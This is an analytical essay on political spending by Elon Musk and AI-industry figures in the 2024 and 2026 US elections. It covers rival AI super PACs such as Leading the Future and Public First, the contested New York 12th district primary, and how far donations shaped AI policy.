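Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, which SpaceX now owns. He had made only modest political donations before the 2024 cycle, according to Fortune (2024). He endorsed Trump on July 13, 2024, and gave $291.5 million over the cycle, all of it to Republicans, according to OpenSecrets figures reported in *Elon Musk has given more to politics in 18 months* (Gioino, 2026). The next largest donor, the banking heir Timothy Mellon, gave $197 million.

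Musk gave about $239 million to America PAC, a super PAC he founded. It had received $118.6 million by October 16, so about half came later. He also gave $20.5 million to RBG PAC, which used the name of the late Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in advertisements presenting Trump as a moderate on abortion. Voters did not learn that he was its only donor until a month after the election.

America PAC spent heavily on door-to-door canvassing. An FEC opinion from March 2024 let it plan that work with Trump's campaign. Texas Majority PAC, a Democratic group, had asked whether it could coordinate canvassing with candidates. The FEC's rules restrict coordination on "public communications", such as broadcast advertisements, mass mailings and telephone banks. The commission concluded that canvassers' scripts and leaflets are not public communications. A super PAC could therefore agree with a campaign on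 which doors to knock on and what to say, and the cost would not count as a donation to the candidate.

Trump's campaign left much of its swing-state canvassing to America PAC and other outside groups. In Axios' *Musk plans massive push for GOP in midterms* (2026), Trump's political adviser James Blair said America PAC had been "an essential partner" in 2024, though he had an interest in praising Musk, who was about to give again. The Guardian reported in October 2024 that an internal system had flagged about a quarter of America PAC's door knocks in Arizona and Nevada as suspicious.

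America PAC also offered people $47, later $100 in Pennsylvania, for each registered swing-state voter they persuaded to sign a petition supporting free speech and gun rights. From October 19, it gave $1 million to a different signer each day. Federal law forbids paying people to register to vote, and critics argued that limiting the prize to registered voters was an indirect way of doing this. The Justice Department warned that the giveaway might be illegal, and Philadelphia's district attorney sued. The day before the election, a judge let it continue after Musk's lawyers said that the group selected the winners as spokespeople rather than drawing them at random.

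Musk's giving went against his stated views on AI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. On August 26, 2024, six weeks after endorsing Trump, he said California should probably pass SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed it. At the same time, Musk was financing a candidate who promised to repeal Biden's AI order, the main federal measure on advanced AI. He said he supported Trump mostly because of immigration, free speech and government regulation of his companies, so AI safety evidently mattered less to him in choosing a president.

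### Musk in the 2026 midterms

In May 2025 Musk said he would "do a lot less" political spending. He fell out with Trump a month later over the president's domestic policy bill, but the two had largely made up by the autumn, according to *‘I’ve done enough’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Musk then gave far more than in 2024, most of it after July 1, 2026. In September alone, he wrote two checks totaling $158 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Republican Senate candidates.

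Published totals differ because they cover different recipients and dates.

| Count | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune | Federal committees, May 2025 to October 14, 2026 | $427.5 million |
| OpenSecrets | Federal outside groups, 2025–26 cycle to October 14 | $445.5 million |
| The New York Times | Federal and state groups, January 1, 2025 to October 14, 2026 | $474 million |
| Brennan Center | Musk together with his company, published October 27 | $483 million |
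| Bloomberg | Candidates and committees, including the final days | $486 million |

Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026) reports the Bloomberg figure and notes that $41 million of it arrived in the last days of the campaign. Without that $41 million, the Bloomberg figure matches the OpenSecrets count. The New York Times total also includes state groups, so adding the $41 million to it would bring Musk's disclosed giving to about $515 million. His total giving was higher, because he also gave to groups that do not disclose their donors.

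In the Times breakdown, $216 million went to America PAC, $168 million to the Senate Leadership Fund and $30 million to the Congressional Leadership Fund, which supports House Republicans. About $212 million of the total effectively supported Ken Paxton in the Texas Senate race. Paxton lost to James Talarico, the Democrat Hoffman had backed. Democrats won both chambers of Congress (Cameron, 2026, *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms*).

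In Michigan, groups linked to Musk supported the Republican Mike Rogers, who lost to Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who wanted a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that El-Sayed used Musk's involvement to attack Rogers. Musk had said in 2023 that AI needed a "referee", but his money was used against the candidate who proposed one.

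Business interests are a more plausible motive than AI policy. *'He basically gets to steer a political party'* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that Musk is pursuing a merger of SpaceX and Tesla, which Democrats have signaled they would examine closely. The political scientist Alex Keena argues in the same article that donations on this scale can shape a party's agenda even when its candidates lose. After the vote, Musk told an interviewer "I'm not MAGA" and said he does not blindly follow Republican policies (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Musk Downplays Support of Republican Candidates After Record Election Spending*).

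### How large the 2024 shift was

Musk accounted for most of the shift in dollars. He gave $291.5 million, nearly 60 times what Andreessen and Horowitz together gave to Right for America. The seven largest individual donors of the 2024 cycle all supported Republicans, according to the OpenSecrets analysis in NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*. But the fortunes of the other leading Republican donors named in the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk tops list of 2024 donors* came from banking, casinos, shipping supplies and hedge funds.

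Other technology investors also supported Trump. David Sacks, a former PayPal executive, co-hosted a San Francisco fundraiser in June 2024 that raised about $12 million. Joe Lonsdale, another Palantir co-founder, gave $1 million to America PAC, according to the Brennan Center. Hoffman and Dustin Moskovitz, however, remained among the largest Democratic donors. Ron Conway, who later helped finance Leading the Future, and Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, supported Harris. More than 100 venture capitalists publicly pledged to vote for her.

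Unlike the investors, employees at several technology companies gave more to Harris than to Trump. OpenSecrets data reported by Reuters in September 2024 showed that staff at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and their families had given Harris about $2.2 million, roughly 40 times what they gave Trump. Workers at Tesla, SpaceX and X, the social network Musk owns, had given Harris about $90,000 and Trump about $33,000. Including Musk's own donations in the company totals would hide that preference.

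### Altman and the inaugural gifts

After the election, executives who had not supported Trump also began giving to him. His inaugural committee raised about $239 million, more than double the record he had set in 2017. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Apple's Tim Cook each gave $1 million of their own money. Meta, Amazon, Google and Nvidia gave $1 million each. Campaign Legal Center calls the fundraising an open invitation to corporate bribery.

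Altman had previously favored Democrats. In 2016 he called Trump a threat to the country and voted for Clinton. In 2019 he hosted a fundraiser for Democratic presidential candidate Andrew Yang, and in 2020 he gave $250,000 to American Bridge, a super PAC supporting Joe Biden. When two Democratic senators wrote to question his inaugural gift, he replied that nobody had sent him such a letter about his donations to Democrats. In July 2025 he called himself "politically homeless".

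Sam Altman's position on regulation also changed. In May 2023 he told the Senate that a federal agency should license the most capable AI models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a model is released would be disastrous. By then OpenAI was a much larger business with a direct interest in lighter rules, which could explain both the new position and the gift.

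### AI policy in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In May his administration dropped a Biden rule that would have limited exports of AI chips to most countries. In July it published an action plan that favored faster development and fewer rules, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Sacks helped shape these policies as the White House adviser on AI and crypto. Campaign Legal Center treats the AI industry's influence on policy as a return on the industry's donations.

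Trump promised to cancel Biden's executive order on AI in December 2023, before Musk, Andreessen or Horowitz endorsed him and a year before the inaugural gifts, so the order of events does not prove that donations shaped his policy. Donors may have supported a candidate who already agreed with them. Congress also refused twice in 2025 to limit state AI laws, although the industry supported the idea.

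Musk, the largest donor, did not get the most on AI either. On January 21, 2025, Trump stood beside Altman to announce Stargate, a data center project that OpenAI and its partners said would cost up to $500 billion. Musk, who had spent nearly 300 times as much as Altman's inaugural gift, publicly said the backers did not have the money, but Trump went ahead with the project.

A reversal soon after a gift would be stronger evidence, and the closest case involves Nvidia's sales to China. In April 2025, NPR reported that the White House had shelved limits on exporting the company's H20 chip after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Florida club. Days later, Nvidia disclosed that the government had imposed the limits after all. The administration lifted them in July, but by then Huang had lobbied Trump directly and the United States was in trade talks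 with China. Either could explain the decision even if the dinner had no effect.

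## Rival AI super PACs in the 2026 midterms

In August 2025, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Joe Lonsdale, who had backed Trump in 2024, joined Democratic donor Ron Conway and OpenAI president Greg Brockman in funding the super PAC Leading the Future. A rival network, Public First, followed within months. The two spent most of their money in primaries, especially on one Manhattan seat, and then largely stayed out of the races that decided control of Congress.

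### Leading the Future

Leading the Future announced more than $100 million in commitments in its launch release, *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (Georgia CEO, 2025). Its super PACs would support candidates who shared its agenda and oppose those who did not, and its nonprofits would develop policy and score legislators. One of its two leaders, Zac Moffatt, founded Targeted Victory, a digital campaign firm that works for Republicans. The other, Josh Vlasto, had worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo and had advised the crypto network Fairshake.

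In April 2026 Moffatt and Vlasto told Axios that they judged candidates by "their commitment to advancing a national regulatory framework on AI". According to The Next Web (2026), the industry argues for preemption on the grounds that 50 separate state regimes would slow development and help China catch up. Leading the Future says it supports regulation as long as Congress takes the lead. But Congress had passed no national framework, so overriding state laws first would have left developers with few binding rules.

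Almost all the money came from one venture capital firm and one married couple.

| Donor | Amount | Date of filing or count |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | $25 million | to March 31, 2026 |
| Ben Horowitz | $25 million | to March 31, 2026 |
| Greg Brockman | $12.5 million | to December 31, 2025 |
| Anna Brockman | $12.5 million | to December 31, 2025 |
| Ron Conway, to the Democratic arm, Think Big | $0.5 million | to December 31, 2025 |
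| Lonsdale Enterprises, to the Republican arm, American Mission | $0.25 million | to December 31, 2025 |
| Perplexity | $0.1 million | to December 31, 2025 |

The table follows Transformer in crediting Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million to its founders. On November 5, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) again put each founder's total at $25 million.

Greg Brockman also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC, in September 2025. At the end of that year, he wrote on X that he and his wife had begun giving to support policies that advance American innovation, and praised the administration's willingness to talk to AI developers. In a February 2026 interview with Wired, he connected the donations to OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit humanity, but he didn't mention a particular bill in either explanation.

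Brockman's $25 million equaled about 8% of the $304.4 million MAGA Inc. held at the start of 2026. Its post-election report, filed on December 3, shows $3.5 million left on November 23. *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks* (Greenwood, 2026) puts its total spending at about $471 million, including more than $170 million in the last three weeks of the campaign. Brockman therefore helped finance a general Republican effort many times larger than Leading the Future's.

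### Public First and Anthropic

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, is tied to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. According to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026), the group wants more public information about AI companies, export controls on AI chips, and rules for high-risk uses. It opposes federal preemption of state AI laws unless Congress sets a strong federal standard.

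Both networks could therefore accept a federal AI law, but they disagree about how strict it should be and whether states may act until it exists. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Rogelberg (2026) observes that a slow Congress suits Leading the Future, while a patchwork of state laws suits Anthropic and Public First. Adam Kovacevich, founder of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argues in the same article that Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic had not promoted state legislation.

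Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In its February announcement, the company argued that groups opposed to AI safeguards were already receiving large sums and that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines". The announcement described support for public education and policy work and did not mention a ban on election spending. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the gift as money for candidates. In its July announcement, Anthropic stated that neither donation could be used to influence any candidate's election.

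That condition limits how Anthropic's money can be spent, but the money can still help the network's election work indirectly. If Anthropic pays for public education, Public First Action can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. The $23.3 million that Koltai traced from the nonprofit to its party super PACs could have come entirely from those other donors. Carson told Newsday (2026) that the nonprofit had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic's first gift. By June 30 it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and only $20 million of that had come from Anthropic.

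Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money to Public First PAC in the second quarter of 2026, and the company's condition did not apply to that gift. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that the PAC raised about $3.4 million that quarter and passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was spending heavily on a House candidate in New York. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave Public First PAC more than $2 million, a figure that may include Amodei's gift. The OpenAI employees were helping to fund a campaign against the network that their company's president had financed.

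Democratic organizers founded another super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, to promote AI safety rules and workers' rights, with funding from tech workers. The Next Web reported that Innovation Council Action, a pro-deregulation nonprofit backed by White House adviser David Sacks, had pledged around $100 million. It planned to choose its targets by scoring lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda.

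### The primary in New York's 12th district

New York's 12th district covers upper and midtown Manhattan and is so Democratic that the June 23 primary effectively chose the successor to the retiring Jerry Nadler. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, was a former computer engineer who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. The law requires major developers to report on their safeguards against catastrophic risks, such as AI-designed viruses. Leading the Future had fought the original bill and accepted a modified version, but still made Bores its main target. Bores said that AI donors had pledged $10 million to stop him.

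Think Big's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which supplied technology to the immigration agency ICE. Bores said he had left Palantir during Trump's first term because of its immigration work. The attack was odd for this network because Lonsdale, one of its backers, had co-founded Palantir, but it suited a liberal district better than an argument for lighter regulation would have. American Mission took a similar approach in a Republican primary in Texas. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that its advertisement for Chris Gober called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI.

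Advertisements for Bores promoted his record on AI safety, and his campaign cited the attacks as evidence that the industry feared him. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged $3.5 million and blamed "OpenAI's threats" for his involvement. Jack Schlossberg, another candidate and a grandson of John F. Kennedy, told Bores that he was caught in a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Vlasto accused Anthropic and its investors of trying to buy the seat. Carson rejected that description and called the contest a fight between "two philosophical movements", both with wealthy supporters.

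Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, won with about 39% of the vote. Bores received about 35%, and Schlossberg came a distant third.

Published totals for the spending against Bores increased over time. In early June, White put Think Big's spending at $6.3 million. Newsday put it at $7.6 million shortly before the vote, and Stan's November figure is more than $8.1 million.

Totals for the spending in his favor differ mainly because they include different groups. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives roughly $13 million for the Public First network, which is consistent with Sledge's finding that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on the race. Rogelberg's $19 million covers all the super PACs that favored stronger safety rules, and Larsen's pledge would account for more than half of the $6 million difference. Stan attributes about $15 million to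 Public First alone, which is hard to reconcile with Sledge's total.

| Outside money in the Democratic primary | Amount |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future, against Bores | about $8.1 million |
| Super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, for Lasher | $10 million |
| Public First, for Bores | about $13 million |
| Other pro-safety super PACs, for Bores | about $6 million |

Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. But with Bloomberg's money included, spending that helped Lasher came to about $18 million, almost as much as the $19 million for Bores. Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul also endorsed Lasher, and Rogelberg describes him as the favorite. The margin of about four points is therefore weak evidence of what either AI network achieved.

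Leading the Future spent $8 million on the race and got the result it wanted when Bores lost, but the winner, Lasher, also supported AI regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech, he said he would not take his cues from either AI company, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation". Public First lost the chance to show that leading on AI safety could win a candidate a seat. Carson had prepared for this before the vote by saying "We win either way" and praising Lasher's record.

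The stronger case for Leading the Future is that it wanted to frighten other politicians. Before the primary, White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior representative would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. It is doubtful that the message worked. Nathan Calvin of the AI safety group Encode said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is an interested party, and the $19 million spent for Bores must also have helped. Still, a candidate considering sponsoring an AI bill could see that Bores had gained national attention and a great deal of money from the fight. Asked about the result,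 Vlasto said the network would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

### Donors withdraw from Leading the Future

The Bores campaign also caused trouble inside OpenAI, where employees criticized Brockman's donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. On June 1, OpenAI stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to super PACs or candidates, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that no outside political group spoke for it. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had told staff in February that OpenAI would not make donations like Anthropic's, and he told CNN that the company wanted to keep control of its political spending, according to Gold in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*. But Lehane had helped found Leading the Future,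 as Hashim and Irwin (2026) point out in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, and this made the separation between the company and the network less convincing.

Ten days after OpenAI's statement, Brockman told staff in a Slack message that he felt "terrible" about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become, and that he and his wife had no plans to give more. Leading the Future had expected another $25 million from them, and in February had told The New York Times that the money would arrive in the first quarter. The Times revealed the change on September 30. Stan (2026) summarizes its account in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

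Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, and Brockman's message supports that explanation. He did not say he had changed his mind about regulation, though he had said in May he disagreed with some of the network's spending decisions. In July a group of OpenAI employees announced they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance. Leading the Future lost a gift about 125 times as large, so the staff's protest affected the balance of money far more than their donations did.

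Other support weakened too. In April, a group of advocacy organizations urged Democratic candidates to refuse the network's help. In October, Jay Carney, who works for Conway, said Conway regretted giving to the network. Conway's $500,000 was a small part of its funds, but he had been its most prominent Democratic backer. Leading the Future then reported no new donations for the third quarter.

OpenAI's own position had also moved away from the network's. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised to keep supporting state AI legislation until Congress acted. Its position on state legislation was closer to Public First's than to Leading the Future's. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

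### The general election

By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races and still held $34 million across its network, according to Bot Mutiny. It eventually spent about $10 million on those races, mostly in safe seats, and ended the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

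Some of its choices are hard to reconcile with its aims. Hashim and Irwin note that it spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

The largest exception to Leading the Future's caution was the Senate race in South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham, who lost to Annie Andrews. They were American Mission and Building the Future, a new committee set up to support data centers. Transformer put Building the Future's spending on Graham at $2.51 million as of December 1. The data center issue may have hurt Graham. Andrews called her "Data Center Darline", and on election day voters elsewhere sided against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

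AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's tracker. The two main networks spent the equivalent of more than a quarter of that sum on the Bores primary alone.

A high overall win rate would show little about what this money achieved. Fairshake claimed a win rate of about 92% for 2026 but won little more than half of its competitive races. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists the competitive general election races called by the morning after the vote, so the same test can be applied to the AI networks. The networks spent some of their money in these races on the primaries.

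| Race | Network and position | Amount | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, for Darline Graham | $4.8 million | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, for Laurie Buckhout (primary) | $509,000 | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, for Rhett Marques (primary) | $960,000 | Marques lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First, against Gabe Evans | $600,000 | Evans lost |
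| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts (primary) | $263,000 | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future didn't get the result it wanted in either of its two races. Public First did in two of its three, although less than half of its money in those three races backed the winning side. White's list left the result open in Montana's 1st district, where American Mission had spent $590,428 on the Republican Aaron Flint. Five races are too few to rank the networks. Fairshake also helped Ricketts more than either network did, spending $13.5 million against his opponent.

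The national result matters more, because Democrats did so well that most outside money for Republicans failed to elect them, whatever its source. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), using filings to November 13, found that 44% of all outside spending in called general election races had backed the winner. For the Republican Senate Leadership Fund, the share was 3%. Every losing candidate in the table was a Republican, including the one Public First opposed. Graham's defeat therefore shows that $4.8 million could not protect a Republican in a bad year for the party, but it does not show that the AI money made her lose.

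Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That overstates its own part, since its network had also backed Republicans who lost. In the summer, Leading the Future's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, had told Axios that the group's money would help build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". Spending on safe seats makes more sense given that longer-term aim, because members who were always going to win may still remember who helped them when Congress votes on preemption.
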